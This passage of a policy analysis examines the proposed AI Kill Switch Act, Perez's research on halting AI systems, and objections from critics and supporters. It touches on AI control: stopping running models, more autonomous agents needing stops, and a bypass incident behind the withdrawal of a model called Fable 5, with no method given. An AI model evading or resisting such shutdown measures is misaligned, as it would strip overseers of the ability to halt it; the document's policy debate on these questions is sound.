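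Language models did the coding, which adds another uncertainty. Using models from rival laboratories guards against the quirks of either one, but both may make the same mistake, especially when judging from a short news report whether a stop *could* have happened. Perez also found that stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous, which he reads as an early sign of the problem with agents. The reason could equally be that people notice a crashed vehicle sooner than a biased risk score and can halt a vehicle more easily.

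Perez's other study covers forty instruments for governing AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, including developers' own frameworks. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully explains how people should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when operation may resume. He also reports that no leading developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running.

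The count of seven calls for some caution because it gives an EU-wide regulation the same weight as a single company's policy, which can hardly be binding in the way a statute is. A survey of AI instruments also leaves out general law, which the government used against Fable 5. The finding that none of the instruments covers resumption is more useful to a drafter because it doesn't depend on how one counts them. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't cover resumption either, though it requires companies to preserve weights and records.

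Perez proposes a duty to maintain a way of stopping an agent at each site where someone can halt it. He also proposes an emergency public power over infrastructure and an enforceable right for supervising authorities and independent evaluators to access evidence. He would add backup channels and measures to repair the damage if a stop failed. The power over infrastructure goes further than the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the Act, the Secretary could give orders to a company that offers a large model, but probably not to one that only rents out accelerators. If the company that ran the model refused to stop it, the Secretary would have to rely on fines and the courts.

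### Objections to a government power to stop AI

In an interview with Reason about the AI Kill Switch Act, Adam Thierer said that a mandatory kill switch over communications technology would be extraordinarily dangerous if someone abused it, and he raised concerns about free speech. For instance, an official could allege a loss of control as a pretext to silence a chatbot that criticised the government. Congress considered a similar emergency power over the internet in 2010, but its supporters abandoned it, partly because of such fears.

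The bill limits officials' power in several ways. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials would have no direct access to developers' servers, and the company would carry out the order itself. The action must also be proportionate, a court can review it, and the Secretary must report to Congress. These limits are worth having, but a company facing large daily fines will usually comply before challenging an order. The broad definition of loss of control would also give officials wide discretion.

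The case of Fable 5 gives supporters of the bill a better reply. The government got the model withdrawn without a kill-switch law, so rejecting the bill wouldn't remove its power to do so again. The bypass that prompted the order doesn't seem to fit any of the bill's four kinds of incident, which suggests that the bill would set a stricter test. But the bill would restrain the government only if it were the only route to an emergency stop, and officials who couldn't meet its conditions could still use export controls, which it doesn't limit.

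Paul worries about disruption, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. He was speaking about Kennedy's bill. The thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt most such software, but a hospital's prescription software would still stop working if it relied on a covered model that was stopped. The Act requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, but only when making the general rules. An emergency order has to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That requirement doesn't mention the harm the stop itself might do, though a drafter could add this in a few words.

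Another objection is that the law would offer false assurance. Thierer expects a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the minimum and no longer compete to exceed it. DW, the German broadcaster, adds that even a successful law would depend on private companies' cooperation. Supporters reply that no law currently guarantees that anyone can shut these systems down, and Lieu's office makes a comparison with cars, which can go fast because they have brakes. MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, calls the bill a commonsense safeguard. His organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI regulation.

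The comparison with brakes is fair, but drivers trust brakes because people test them. The bill requires companies to maintain a capability but not to practise using it, and it mandates audits only after an emergency order. A company could therefore comply for years without ever testing its switch. The Secretary could answer much of Thierer's objection by requiring drills in the detailed rules.

Thierer also argues that the bill would put American developers at a disadvantage, since US law does not govern Chinese systems. That argument would be stronger against lengthy approvals before release than against an off-switch, which a company earning $500 million a year from a system can probably afford. Reason reports concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction" to the Hugging Face attack. The published draft is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its sponsors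 had evidently written most of it by then.

Finally, attackers could target an off-switch. Critics of the 2010 internet proposal objected that central control would create a single point of failure. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids a central switch, so an attacker couldn't turn off every company's models by breaking into one government computer, but might forge an order. The bill has no procedure for a company to check that an order is genuine, and a company with 90 minutes to comply would have little time to work one out.
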